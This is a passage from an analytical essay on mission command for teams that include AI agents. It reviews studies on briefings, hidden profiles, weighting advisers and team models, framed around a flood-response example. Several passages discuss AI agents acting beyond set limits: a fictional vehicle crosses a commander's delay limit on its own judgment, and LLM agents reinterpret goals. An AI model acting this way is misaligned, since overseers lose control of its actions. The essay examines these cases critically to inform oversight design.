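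Both the briefings and the training affected members' mental models, and teams with better mental models communicated and performed better. Marks and colleagues also found that mental models and communication predicted performance more strongly in new situations than in routine ones. This fits the theory behind commander's intent, because a team in a familiar situation can rely on habit. The evidence that briefings affect mental models is stronger than the evidence that mental models affect performance. The researchers chose which briefing each team received but could not assign mental models, so other differences between teams may explain some of the link between mental models and performance.

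A briefing also goes out of date. A series of US Navy experiments examined what teams can do about this while they work. The research began after two disasters in the Persian Gulf, involving the warships USS *Stark* and USS *Vincennes*, drew attention to decisions under stress. Its central distinction is between explicit coordination, in which members ask one another for information and help, and implicit coordination, in which they anticipate what others need and supply it unasked. Implicit coordination saves time but requires members to have a similar picture of the situation.

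Sixty military officers took part in the main experiment, according to Serfaty (1996), in *Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training*. They worked in five-person teams in a simulated combat information centre, the room from which a warship's crew tracks aircraft and ships and decides whether to fire. A tactical action officer led four specialists, who had to work out which contacts were hostile. Green (1994), in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*, describes the three conditions:

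- Control teams received no significant training between the two rounds of tests.
- Trained teams learned to recognise stress in themselves and others, and to adapt how they coordinated. They watched examples of good and bad teamwork and practised in two scenarios.
- Trained teams with updates received the same training, and every three minutes a prompt told the leader to give the team a short assessment of the situation. Members also learned how to use these updates.

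Observers rated each team from 1 to 7 before and after. Green's averages are as follows:

| Condition | Performance before | Performance after | Gain | Gain in teamwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.56 | 3.58 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Training | 3.56 | 4.28 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Training and updates | 4.69 | 5.52 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The training condition made a statistically significant difference to both performance and teamwork. Entin and Serfaty (1999), in *Adaptive Team Coordination*, likewise report that trained teams scored higher than they had before training and higher than the control group. Serfaty links the gain to a large shift in communication, with members anticipating more of what others needed, which the anticipation ratio is designed to measure.

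The case for the updates is much weaker. Teams that received them gained only about 0.1 points more than teams with training alone, and Green did not test whether that difference could be due to chance. The teams with updates were also more than a point ahead before the training began. In the updates' favour, teams that received them improved equally in low-stress and high-stress scenarios, while teams with training alone improved less under high stress. But there were only twelve teams across the three conditions, and the observers at the two test sites scored quite differently. The effect of stress is also unclear. Serfaty reports that training helped most when stress was high, whereas Green, who analysed two of the experiment's five kinds of measure, found no significant effect of stress.

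An update from the leader can also do harm. Once the leader has described the situation, members need to report only what differs, which reduces talk but means they have to contradict the leader to report it. Green warns that updates must not suppress dissent and recommends training subordinates to speak up, since one of them may know a critical fact that the leader doesn't. In the old study of bomber crews, the pilot's view prevailed even when it was wrong, which suggests that subordinates will not speak up on their own. The flood commander could end each update by asking what anyone has seen that contradicts it.

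### What carries over to AI subordinates

All the subordinates in these experiments were people. Hepworth and colleagues ask which principles of mission command a machine could follow. They begin with ratings that the analyst Robert Bunker published in 2020 and raise four of the six:

| Principle | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 | Reason for the new rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | A commander can gain confidence in a machine, but the machine cannot trust the commander |
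| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, in a functional sense | The machine can hold a working model of the mission, its limits and the intent |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes | Intent gives the machine goals and limits to guide its decisions |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes | Orders specify the result and leave the method open |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds | The machine can combine known actions to solve a problem that nobody programmed it for |
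| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | Machines can calculate risks and compare them |

Mutual trust matters partly because it affects how boldly a human subordinate dares to act, and one who expects blame for any departure from the plan will stick to it. An AI agent may not need that reassurance, but then only its instructions and training determine how far it will go. The commander therefore has to set explicit limits for the agent that people who trust each other could leave unsaid.

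The higher ratings are based on a review of the literature and a fictional story, so they are a reasoned forecast. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that research on shared understanding has measured only the humans' side, and that nobody has settled how to define or measure a machine's understanding.

In their story, a soldier is badly wounded and aircraft cannot reach the unit, so the commander assigns the evacuation to a robotic ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses the one with moderate cover. In a spoken order, the commander puts concealment above speed and tells the vehicle to report if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. The vehicle then repeats the mission and its main constraints back to the commander.

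On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected. It slows down, which adds 2–3% to the journey, and only informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway because the intent was to save the soldier, stay hidden and avoid delay. The commander approves once contact returns, and the soldier reaches hospital.

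Hepworth and colleagues use the story to argue for what they call meaningful human command. The more familiar standard in debates about autonomous weapons is meaningful human control, under which a person supervises a machine closely enough to intervene. Hepworth and colleagues object to this standard because an enemy can jam the link that supervision depends on, and because waiting for approval slows the machine down. Under human command, a person sets the purpose and limits, and the machine acts alone within bounds that its developers have tested. The person remains responsible for the mission, much as officers already answer for what their human subordinates do.

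The argument about the link is persuasive, because a rule that requires constant supervision cannot work where supervision is impossible. But the story only briefly covers its hardest moment, when the vehicle crossed a limit that the commander had set and the commander happened to agree. Limits protect nobody if a machine may cross any of them when it judges that the purpose requires it, but the wounded soldier could die beside a fallen tree if the machine may never cross one. A commander can say in advance which limits may be crossed to achieve the purpose and which may not. For the flood team, the ban on driving into moving water should always hold, while a chief who cannot reach the commander may have to accept a delay of more than 30 minutes.

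A deeper objection is that an agent may reinterpret the commander's intent while carrying it out. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that agents built on large language models do this when they break a goal into smaller goals and reorder them as circumstances change. The truck agent might divide "stock each shelter before evacuees reach it" into loading, routing and arriving on time. After the bridge closes, it might put arrival time first and send the trucks half full. The water would arrive before the evacuees, but the shelter would run out that night, well short of the 24 hours in the end state.

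People also reinterpret intent, as the four battalions showed, so a commander can still share it with agents but should have them show how they interpret it. When the truck agent repeats its instructions, it should also list its smaller goals and say which it would give up first. The chief could then notice that the agent had made full loads its lowest priority.

The purpose of a task can also be lost when an AI agent delegates parts of it further. Hepworth and colleagues expect machines to divide a mission and pass parts of it to other machines. In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) say that existing methods for dividing and delegating tasks rely on simple rules and cannot adapt well to change or unexpected failure. Their proposed framework would transfer authority and accountability along with the task, and make roles, boundaries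 and intent clear at each step. It has much in common with mission command, although it starts from software agents and allows either a person or an AI to delegate.

Some practitioners already give agents intent. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) describes running dozens of agents at home under mission command. The agents look for underpriced computer hardware and buy it before resellers can, even when their owner is out of reach. Nichols reports that agents can receive intent, but that learning how to give it took failures and refinement. This is one person's account of a hobby with modest stakes. Nichols also stresses that an agent given an order is not answerable in the way a person would be, so the commander has to own all the risk.

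Shattuck and Woods's design would provide better evidence. A commander could write down the expected response to a set of surprises, give the agent the intent and the same surprises, and compare the answers. With people, 32 decisions took four battalions several weeks. With software, a commander can test hundreds of simulated surprises before an operation and repeat the same one several times to check whether the agent's answer is stable. As in the battalion study, matching answers would need to be interpreted with caution, because an agent can also reach the expected answer for the wrong reason.

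### Giving agents an explicit representation of goals

An intent statement is a few sentences of text that each reader has to connect to events. A commander can instead store the goals in a form that both people and software can consult. *Navigating Team Cognition* (Carraway, Chang and colleagues, 2023) proposes one called Goal Terrain, a graphic display of the team's goals and subgoals. It shows the progress made on each and a forecast of whether it is still achievable. Agents can query and update the same information.

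Goal Terrain also attaches news to the goals it affects. An ordinary flood map would mark the bridge as closed, and everyone would have to work out the consequences. Goal Terrain would show the closure under the goal "stock the school before evacuees arrive" and change that goal's forecast from likely to impossible. The closure would not affect the goal of clearing the lowest streets, so the search agent would receive no alert.

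Carraway and colleagues expect this to shorten communication and help agents offer assistance without waiting for a request. They present a concept and outline how researchers might test it, but give no results. The concept's weak point is likely to be upkeep, because someone has to enter the goals, decide how each depends on the others and revise them when the commander's priorities change. If the display still shows the school as the shelter after the chiefs have switched to the sports hall, it will quickly spread the old plan.

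Other researchers have worked on languages a commander could use to express such goals. Hepworth and colleagues point to JSwarm, a compact language for directing groups of robots that borrows its structure from Jingulu, an Aboriginal Australian language. They also describe Onto4MAT, a formal vocabulary for team goals, roles, limits and reasons. Members of their group helped create both. These tools would remove some ambiguity, such as the two meanings of an "open" road, but only for distinctions their designers thought to include.

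Sharing goals may improve a team's performance less than a commander expects. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025) compared three AI agents: one that inferred a human teammate's goals and told the person what it had inferred, one that did so only on request, and one that did not infer goals. Sharing the inferences improved how people perceived the collaboration but did not significantly improve performance on the task. The agent was telling people about their own goals, which they presumably knew, so a display of other members' goals might help more. Still, a commander who introduces such a display should check whether it improves decisions, not only whether the team likes it.

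### Framing the problem before consulting AI tools

Everything so far assumes that the commander has framed the problem before stating the purpose. Richard Farnell, a US Army officer, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that AI tools make it tempting for staffs to skip this step. If an officer asks a tool for the best course of action, the answer has to rest on assumptions about what the problem is, what counts as success and how much risk is acceptable. Different parts of a staff may then receive fast, detailed answers to different problems.

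Farnell gives the example of an adversary declaring a three-day maritime exclusion zone near an important island chain in the Indo-Pacific. Commercial ships divert and allies ask the United States for support. The commander has to offer the president options, such as contesting the zone, showing presence without entering it, or staying outside and applying pressure elsewhere. The best option depends on the political aims, the acceptable risk of escalation and the messages the United States wants to send. If planners turn to AI before they have agreed on these, it may produce a technically sound plan that reflects the assumptions of a single service. The other services will interpret the plan according to their own assumptions, and the disagreement will surface later, when there is less time to resolve it.

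The same thing could happen on a smaller scale in the flood. Each chief might ask their section's agents for the best plan for the evening. The boat agent would plan around the number of people rescued and the truck agent around the tonnes delivered. Each plan could be excellent on its own, but both could rely on the same diesel.

Farnell bases this argument on professional experience, not an experiment. Farnell credits the speed of the coalition's success in the 1991 Gulf War to shared mental models that allowed units to act without constant coordination. This is hard to reconcile with Endsley and Jones's account, in which the air campaign depended on slow central orders. The mechanism is still plausible, and it fits Endsley and Jones's observation that effective crews frame the problem first.

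Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, fear the opposite effect, that staffs who rely on the same AI models will come to think alike and lose the variety of views that would let someone notice what the models miss. This argument also lacks experimental evidence. Both fears could be justified, depending on how a team uses its tools. Sections may come to understand the situation differently if they put different questions to separate tools, but they may agree on the same mistake if they all ask one model the same question.

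A commander can guard against both by having each chief write down the problem, the plan's assumptions and what would count as success before anyone consults an agent. The commander then compares the two versions, settles the differences and states the intent. After that, the chiefs ask their agents for plans. They keep their original notes so that they can see where an agent has changed their minds and judge whether the change was justified.

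## How does what subordinates know reach the commander?

A statement of intent helps subordinates respond to new facts, but the commander needs those facts too, and subordinates usually learn them first. In the flood team, the search agent may spot a stranded household, or the supplies chief may learn that a warehouse has lost power, and the commander finds out only if someone passes the news up.

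### Why facts fail to reach the commander

Subordinates have to leave things out. If the search agent reviews 400 drone images in an hour, the rescue chief may give the commander three sentences about them. The chief picks what matters for rescue, so a crack in an embankment in the corner of one image may go unreported, even though the trucks use the road beside it. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide for executives, warns that what staff members report will reflect the view from their own jobs. It adds that technical staff may give too much detail and still need encouragement to be forthcoming.

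Time pressure makes subordinates report less. *Decisionmaking in Military Command Teams* (Lane and Monk, 1992) summarises a US Navy experiment in which researchers raised the pace of a simulated battle by 35%. The four-person teams sent 25% fewer messages and performed 10% worse. They cut back most on messages about events furthest in the future, and a commander needs those messages to prepare.

Asking questions helps, but commanders often need some of the missing knowledge to ask good ones. A commander with no reason to worry about the embankment won't ask about it.

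### A small hidden profile

Discussion may not bring out the missing facts either. Suppose the commander and the two chiefs have to choose a night shelter, either a sports hall or a college:

| Fact | Commander | Rescue chief | Supplies chief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sports hall has room for everyone | ● | ● | ● |
| The sports hall has beds | ● | ● | ● |
| The sports hall is near the hospital | ● | ● | ● |
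| The college has a kitchen | ● | ● | ● |
| The college stands on higher ground | ● | | |
| Boats can land at the college gate | | ● | |
| The college has its own generator | | | ● |

If every fact counts equally, the college is better, with four points in its favour to the hall's three. But each person knows three points for the hall and only two for the college, so all three prefer the hall. None of them believes anything false, and they have no disagreement to prompt them to look further.

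This is a hidden profile, a problem that members can solve only by pooling facts scattered among them. In an early study of such problems, published in 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus found that group discussion favours information that members already share.

Chance alone could produce much of this bias. Suppose each of the three people mentions each fact they know with a probability of 50%, independently. The probability that at least one of them mentions a fact all three know is then 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, compared with 50% for a fact only one of them knows. To see that the college is better, the commander needs to hear both chiefs' private facts, and the probability of hearing both is only 25%.

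Condensed reports make the problem worse. If each chief sends only a recommendation, the commander hears "sports hall" twice and becomes more confident in the wrong choice. The supplies chief may leave out the generator because it did not change the recommendation. The commander would learn more by asking each chief for everything they know in favour of each site, and by asking before stating a preference. *Majority Decision-Making Works Best Under Conditions of Leadership Ambiguity* argues that a clear leader may dominate the discussion, end it too early and silence dissent. The argument is theoretical, but it fits the old study of bomber crews and their pilots.

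### How much difference the leader makes

A leader can also draw out what followers know. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025), 249 people led teams through hidden-profile puzzles. Each leader led six teams of three people and six teams of three AI agents built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. About half the leaders started with people and the rest with agents. Followers could exchange text messages with the leader but not with one another.

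In one puzzle, the team had to identify a rare fish and the virus infecting it, each from five possible answers. Every member received eight clues, and half the clues for each question were private. Some clues ruled out an answer (for example, the fish lacked the yellow spots of one species), and others were distractions, such as a fact about a species' migration. Even the full set of clues sometimes left several answers possible, so leaders divided 100 points among the five answers according to how likely they thought each one was. They scored higher the closer they came to the correct division.

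The researchers randomly assigned followers to leaders several times to separate a leader's contribution from the luck of having a good team. Replacing an average leader with one a standard deviation better raised the team's performance by about 0.65 standard deviations. The leader's identity alone explained 57% of the variation in performance with AI agents and 50% with people. Part of the leaders' effect came from skills that would help anyone with such puzzles, but it was still around 0.55 standard deviations after the researchers controlled for leaders' typing speed, fluid intelligence and ability to solve similar puzzles alone.

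Good leaders, those one standard deviation above average, solved 53% of the problems correctly. Bad leaders, those one standard deviation below, solved 10%. Weidmann and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question on which the clues rule out answers B, C and D and leave A and E equally likely:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct division | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Typical good leader | 50 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
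| Typical bad leader | 28 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Pure guess | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The bad leader learned very little from the followers and gave an answer that was close to a guess, although the team had enough clues to eliminate three of the five options.

Leaders who did well with AI agents generally did well with people. The correlation between the two scores was 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for random measurement error. Controlling for leaders' puzzle-solving skills lowered the corrected correlation to 0.69. A commander who is good at getting information from people will probably be good at getting it from AI agents, at least in a task like this. Organisations might test or train commanders with AI teams, since the AI version cost $23 per participant, compared with $114 for the human version.

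Successful leaders asked more questions, had more back-and-forth exchanges and said "we" and "us" more often, but they did not write more words than others. Positive emotional language was also linked to success in human teams, but only weakly in AI teams. These five measures of communication explained only 14% of the differences between leaders of people and 8% of those between leaders of agents. The researchers did not instruct anyone to communicate differently, so a bad leader may not improve just by asking more questions. Much may depend on asking the right questions and combining the answers well.

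Eagerness to lead was a poor guide to ability. People who overrated their own performance were more eager to lead, whether the followers were people or agents. People who judged their own performance accurately contributed slightly more to human teams. The link was similar in AI teams but statistically uncertain.

The setting was much easier than a flood. The puzzles were short, and the leader had a list of possible answers to ask about. The followers were cooperative and had no other work and no subordinates of their own. Some leaders reported that strong human followers were better to work with than the agents, because the humans filtered information and occasionally suggested how to approach the puzzle. Later models may do both better.

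The experiment does not show whether AI agents would pool their clues without a leader, because these followers could not talk to one another. Researchers could test this by dividing the same clues among a leaderless group of agents that can talk to one another, and giving all the clues to a single agent. If the single agent did much better, the group's members would be failing to share what they knew.

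### Which reports deserve the most weight

A real commander receives judgements as well as clues, and some of the judgements are wrong. Ilgen, Major and colleagues, in *Decision Making in Teams*, start from a model in which one person decides by giving a weight to each of several cues. Team members may have different cues, and may weight the same cue differently. In their example, a factory team is choosing a robot. The purchasing agent and the production manager both know the price, but may disagree about how much it matters. If each sends the leader only a recommendation, the leader cannot see that they weighted the price differently.

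Hollenbeck, Ilgen and colleagues (1995), in *Multilevel Theory of Team Decision Making*, extended this approach to teams in which specialists advise a leader who decides. Their theory explains the accuracy of the leader's decisions by three properties of the team:

| Property | Meaning | How it could fail in the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Team informity | How much of the relevant information members have when they form their judgements | Nobody gives the boat agent the latest river reading |
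| Staff validity | How well members' recommendations predict the correct decision | The boat agent has the reading but underestimates how fast the river will rise |
| Hierarchical sensitivity | How well the leader weights the recommendations | The boat agent is right, but the commander believes a less reliable forecast |

Each failure needs its own remedy, because better reporting won't correct an agent's misinterpretation of the river, and the commander may still ignore a better forecast.

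Hollenbeck and colleagues tested the theory in two studies with 492 students, using a computer simulation of command and control. *Extending the multilevel theory of team decision making* (Hollenbeck, Ilgen and colleagues, 1998) reports on 95 four-person teams that carried out a simulated naval task. The theory's variables accounted for over half of the variation in the teams' accuracy. Kang (2015), in *A proposed improvement to the multilevel theory for hierarchical decision-making teams*, prefers a simpler model with two variables, the overall validity of members' judgements and the leader's skill in weighting them. A commander still benefits from treating informity separately, because the commander can then tell whether a bad recommendation came from missing facts or poor judgement.

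Having team members learn one another's jobs may not improve staff validity. *Role formation within hierarchical decision making teams with distributed expertise* (Sego, 1994) reports an experiment in which 240 people worked in four-person teams. Those with experience of three of the team's jobs made less accurate judgements than those with experience of one. Stress also reduced accuracy.

The arithmetic of weighting shows how much hierarchical sensitivity can matter. Suppose three advisers forecast when the bridge will flood. Their errors are independent and average out to zero over many forecasts, but have standard deviations of 1, 2 and 4 hours. If the commander takes a simple average, the standard deviation of the combined error is

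√(1² + 2² + 4²) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.53 hours.

This is worse than listening only to the best adviser. The most accurate combination weights each forecast in proportion to one divided by the square of its error, so the weights stand in the ratio 1 : 1/4 : 1/16. As shares of the total they are about 76%, 19% and 5%, and the combined error is

1 ÷ √(1 + 1/4 + 1/16) ≈ 0.87 hours.

| How the commander combines the forecasts | Weights | Combined error |
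|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.53 hours |
| Best adviser only | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 hours |
| Weights fitted to reliability | 76%, 19%, 5% | 0.87 hours |
| The same weights in the wrong order | 5%, 19%, 76% | 3.07 hours |

The fitted weights improve on the best adviser by only about eight minutes. Mistaking the worst adviser for the best produces twice the error of a simple average. A commander who does not know which adviser is reliable is therefore safer giving every adviser equal weight.

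The calculation also assumes that the advisers' errors are independent. If all three use the same river gauge, and it adds an error with a standard deviation of one hour to every forecast, the combined error rises from 0.87 to about 1.33 hours, and no weighting can bring it below one hour. The commander should therefore ask where each adviser got the data before treating three matching forecasts as confirmation.

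To weight advisers correctly, a commander needs evidence about each one. Earlier studies had conflicting results on how well leaders do this. *Antecedents of leader utilization of staff input* examined whether leaders' experience and their knowledge of advisers' confidence and past accuracy could explain the conflict, using 84 leaders who each made 63 decisions. With AI agents, a commander can have software log every forecast and compare it with the outcome. This record will mislead the commander if it covers only ordinary days, because the agent that predicts normal traffic best may be the worst at predicting a flood.

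Subordinates can also help by saying how confident they are in their opinions. In another navy experiment that Lane and Monk summarise, the leader of a three-person team had to decide whether a contact was neutral or hostile. Teams coped better with the loss of a critical piece of information when subordinates reported both their opinions and how confident they were.

### When more reporting goes with worse results

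Lane and Monk's own experiment is a reason to be wary of asking for more reports when information gets lost on the way up. They studied seven four-person teams (27 military officers and one civilian) at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Each team defended an aircraft carrier against a simulated air attack. Three subordinates each watched one sector, took imprecise sensor readings of approaching aircraft, and reported which ones they thought were hostile and how confident they were. The leader then worked out where the main attack was coming from.

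Each team played six rounds of about 35 minutes and could send only preset messages. It lost points when enemy aircraft got through, when it attacked neutral aircraft, and when it sent too few weapons against a target. The team averages, from best to worst, were as follows:

| Team | Final strength (%) | Messages to the leader per round | Members with tactical training |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 85.0 | 4.8 | 75% |
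| F | 80.7 | 0.7 | 75% |
| E | 71.3 | 3.5 | 100% |
| G | 68.8 | 0.3 | 50% |
| B | 61.3 | 2.3 | 50% |
| A | 44.3 | 9.3 | 50% |
| D | 41.2 | 7.3 | 0% |

The two weakest teams sent the most messages upward. More upward messages also correlated with fewer actions to identify each aircraft (-0.41) and lower confidence in the identifications (-0.35). Lane and Monk argue that subordinates who were busy reporting took fewer sensor readings, so they were less sure of what they reported, and the team used its weapons less effectively as a result.

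The figures are weak evidence that reporting caused the bad results, and seven teams are too few to settle the question. The best team sent more upward messages than the average of about four per round, and among the five strongest teams, those that sent more messages did not tend to have lower strength. Inexperience could explain both the many messages and the poor results in team D, since people who don't know what they are looking at may report more and also fight badly. That explanation works less well for team A, which had as many tactically trained members as B and G.

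Lane and Monk also counted messages without measuring their usefulness, so their finding does not contradict the navy research in which better teams supplied information before anyone asked for it. One warning that the bridge is about to close is more useful than nine reports that it is still open. A commander can ask subordinates to report changes and anything that threatens the plan, instead of reporting regularly on everything.

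A human subordinate has to stop watching the river to write a report, but the search agent can send one in moments. With agents, the scarce resource is the commander's time to read. In another experiment that Lane and Monk describe, too much information overloaded leaders, while leaders with a lot of authority and too little information interfered in their subordinates' work. The amount of information a commander receives should therefore match the decisions the commander has to make.

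### Who should talk to whom

Subordinates can share what they know with each other instead of passing it through the commander. Lane and Monk describe a four-person experiment in which subordinates who shared their opinions used information more effectively and depended less on their leader. When they did not share, the team did better with an active leader. The leader therefore matters most when members have no other way to combine what they know.

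Formal structure may matter less than the quality of the information. In their own experiment with seven teams, Lane and Monk varied whether subordinates could see identified enemies in other sectors and whether the leader could move resources between sectors. Neither change had a significant effect on the final score, although with so few teams the experiment could easily have missed a modest one. Making hostile and neutral aircraft harder to tell apart significantly increased false alarms and reduced confidence.

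Researchers have studied team structure directly using ELICIT, a game from a US Department of Defense research programme in which players combine scattered clues about a terrorist plot. In a hierarchy, players pass information through leaders, while in an "edge" organisation they can share it more freely as equals. *Comparison of situational awareness in hierarchical C2 and edge network structures* (2010) measures shared and distributed awareness separately in the two structures. Separating them matters most for a hierarchy, whose members know different things by design. *It's a small world after all* adds an analysis of communication records, which can show whether a team organised as a hierarchy actually behaves like one.

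Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Network Structure and Performance in Information and Solution Spaces*, used a modified version of ELICIT to separate the search for facts from the search for explanations. Clustering, the degree to which a person's contacts are also in contact with each other, helped people explore the available facts, because those who know what others have found can look elsewhere. But it hindered the search for explanations, because people also saw each other's theories and converged on them too soon.

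In the flood team, this suggests letting the boat agent and truck agent exchange road reports freely, while the commander collects the two chiefs' recommendations separately. The chiefs can discuss their recommendations after both have given them.

A central leader can help keep opinions independent. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* reports an experiment with 1,620 people on how groups move from an established answer that is no longer correct to a new one. Centralised networks could help because people at the edges could share ideas only through those at the centre. This bottleneck reduced their influence on one another, so a variety of new ideas survived. Such a bottleneck may keep a vital fact from the supplies chief, but it can also stop the rescue chief's mistaken theory from spreading. It is probably safest for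 a commander to let members share facts directly and to gather their interpretations centrally.

How a commander divides the work also affects what members notice about each other. In *Awareness and C2 Organizational Structure* (Entin, Diedrich and colleagues, 2002), seven six-person teams of military officers each worked under two structures. In the functional structure, each officer specialised in one type of task, such as air warfare, with equipment spread over several ships. In the divisional structure, each officer had one ship and a mixture of tasks. The flood team is functional, since one section handles rescue and the other handles supplies. A divisional version would give each chief one district of the town, with both boats and trucks.

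Officers rated their own workload and estimated their teammates'. The researchers measured awareness by how closely the estimates matched the self-ratings. Overall, accuracy did not differ between the structures. Teams with the functional structure estimated one another's workload more accurately in the first round, but the difference had disappeared by the second. Entin and colleagues suggest that the heavier workload in the functional structure made members pay more attention to each other. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and awareness of workload is only a small part of awareness of the situation.

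When teams in the faster navy simulation came under pressure, they sent fewer messages, even though they had more to report. If the rescue chief goes quiet for twenty minutes, the commander should find out how busy the chief is before assuming that nothing has happened.

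## What must a commander know about the AI subordinates?

A report from an AI agent can mislead a commander who does not know how the agent produced it. Suppose the boat agent and the truck agent send different flood maps. One agent may be using old data, the two may weigh the same data differently, or each map may be right for its own vehicles. To tell these cases apart, the commander needs a good team model, meaning a working understanding of the subordinates. Better team models ought to lead to better decisions, but the most direct test of this in a human-AI hierarchy gave a mixed result.

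### An experiment with conflicting maps

In Narayanan and Feigh's relief-supply experiment, each of the 80 participants placed food and a generator on an 8-by-8 grid map. Each resource covered a 2-by-2 block of squares, so it could go in any of 49 positions. One AI agent suggested where to put the food and another suggested where to put the generator, and the participant could accept or override either suggestion. Some participants received conflicting maps from the two agents.

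Food was most useful where many people lived, and the generator was most useful where the power was out. Both also had to be placed away from floods and no-go areas. Participants could see maps of population and power cuts, but not the original maps of floods and no-go areas. Each agent combined those two maps into a composite, which ranged from green for the most useful squares to black for the least useful. After each of the 12 tasks, participants saw how well they had placed each resource.

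Each agent was right half the time. The experimenters varied two things, with 20 people in each of the four resulting groups:

- **Dissonance.** In half the groups, the agents processed the flood and no-go data differently. When one agent's composite map was wrong, the other agent's map was right. In the other groups, both agents always showed the same composite map, which was wrong in 6 of the 12 tasks.
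- **Team model.** After five practice tasks, half the groups read instructions about how the agents processed information and tended to err. If their agents were in dissonance, they learned that the agents were inconsistent and how this affected the maps. The other groups received no such instructions.

The table shows how participants with a team model compared with those without one.

| Measure | Agents consistent | Agents in dissonance |
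|---|---|---|
| Decision quality | No significant difference (p = 0.84) | Worse on average (p < 0.01) |
| Clicks to view information | Fewer (p < 0.001) | Fewer (p < 0.01) |
| Time per decision | Shorter (p < 0.001) | Shorter (p < 0.001) |
| Agreement with the agents | Higher (p < 0.001) | Higher (p < 0.05) |
| Mental demand and effort, self-rated | No difference reported | Lower (p < 0.05) |

A team model made the job faster and easier. But people who had one made worse decisions on average when the agents conflicted, which is when a team model should help most.

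Narayanan and Feigh point out that people with a team model improved over the 12 tasks. During dissonance, their scores on a 0 to 100 scale rose by about 1.03 per task, which was statistically significant, while the scores of people without a team model rose by about 0.57 per task, which was not. This is weak evidence that a team model speeds up learning, because a significant trend and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. The p-values suggest that the ±0.4 margin on each estimate is a standard error. If so, the difference of about 0.46 between the trends has a standard error of about 0.57 and could easily be due to chance.

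Narayanan and Feigh measured how often participants responded appropriately, by accepting right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones, and the team model did not change this rate. They conclude that the model did not cause blind compliance. But the agents were right only half the time, so if participants agreed with them more often while this rate stayed the same, they must have accepted more wrong suggestions as well as more right ones. For example, someone who accepts 80% of right suggestions and 60% of wrong ones agrees with the agents much more often than someone who accepts 60% of right ones and 40% of wrong ones, but both respond appropriately 60% of the time.

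Narayanan and Feigh also suggest that a team model helps people judge their agents more fairly. During dissonance, participants without a team model thought the food agent caused trouble more often, although both agents were equally reliable. But participants rated two agents on seven scales in two conditions. That allows 28 comparisons, of which one or two would probably reach p < 0.05 by chance.

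### Vigilance and the illusion of understanding

Narayanan and Feigh offer two connected explanations for the worse decisions. People without a team model saw that the maps conflicted, became suspicious and checked more carefully. People with a team model knew why the maps conflicted and felt that they had the problem under control, an "illusion of understanding".

The clicks and decision times fit the first explanation, since people without a team model looked at more information and took longer. They also did so when the agents were consistent, but then their decisions were no better, probably because of the experiment's design. During dissonance, a correct composite map was always available, so a careful person could benefit from it. When the agents were consistent and wrong, both showed the same wrong map and nobody could see the correct one, so checking more carefully couldn't help.

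The experiment cannot show whether dissonance itself helps or harms a commander, because the groups with conflicting agents also had better information. A fairer comparison would make a correct map available equally often in both conditions.

The illusion of understanding is harder to test, because nobody asked participants how well they thought they understood the agents. It is plausible because a person can know why two maps differ without knowing which is right. The experimenters had randomised the order of the errors, so the agents' past behaviour was little help either. People without a team model may have done better by looking at both maps and choosing places that were good on each. Suppose site A scores 10 on one map and 0 on the other, while site B scores 7 on both. If the maps are equally likely to be right, A scores 5 on average and B scores 7, but someone who opens only one map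 may never notice B.

Researchers could separate these explanations by making everyone open both maps before deciding. If the gap between the groups disappeared, a lack of checking would have caused it. They could also ask participants before each decision how confident they were. High confidence in poor decisions would be evidence of an illusion.

Knowing how an AI assistant works may make people less careful when they use it. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote cover letters with an AI assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. Some had read about how the assistant worked, and others about what it did. Those who had read about how it worked understood it better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors.

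A flood chief who has learned that the search agent performs poorly on dark images should also have a rule for handling that weakness, such as sending a boat to check any street the agent has cleared after sunset. Without the rule, the chief might know about the weakness and still skip the check.

### When agreement between agents is informative

When maps conflict, the commander at least knows that something is wrong. With consistent agents, participants saw two identical maps that were wrong half the time, so they could not use the agreement to judge whether the maps were right.

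Agreement between agents was much more useful in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment in which teams of people answered questions with help from two AI agents. When the agents agreed, teams that switched to the agents' answer were usually right, and teams were much less likely to reject good advice. When the agents disagreed and a team revised its answer, the team chose between them by reputation in only about 4% of cases and by stated confidence in about another 4%.

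The two results are compatible because agreement between agents, like agreement between forecasts, is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose a question has four possible answers and each of two agents is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers, they agree on the right answer 49% of the time and on the same wrong answer 3% of the time. When they agree, they are therefore right about 94% of the time (49 ÷ 52). If both agents depend on the same data and always give the same answer, that answer is still right only 70% of the time.

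A commander must know how the agents are related as well as what each can do, because even agents that read different data may make the same mistake if they run on the same language model.

### A missing team model and a false one

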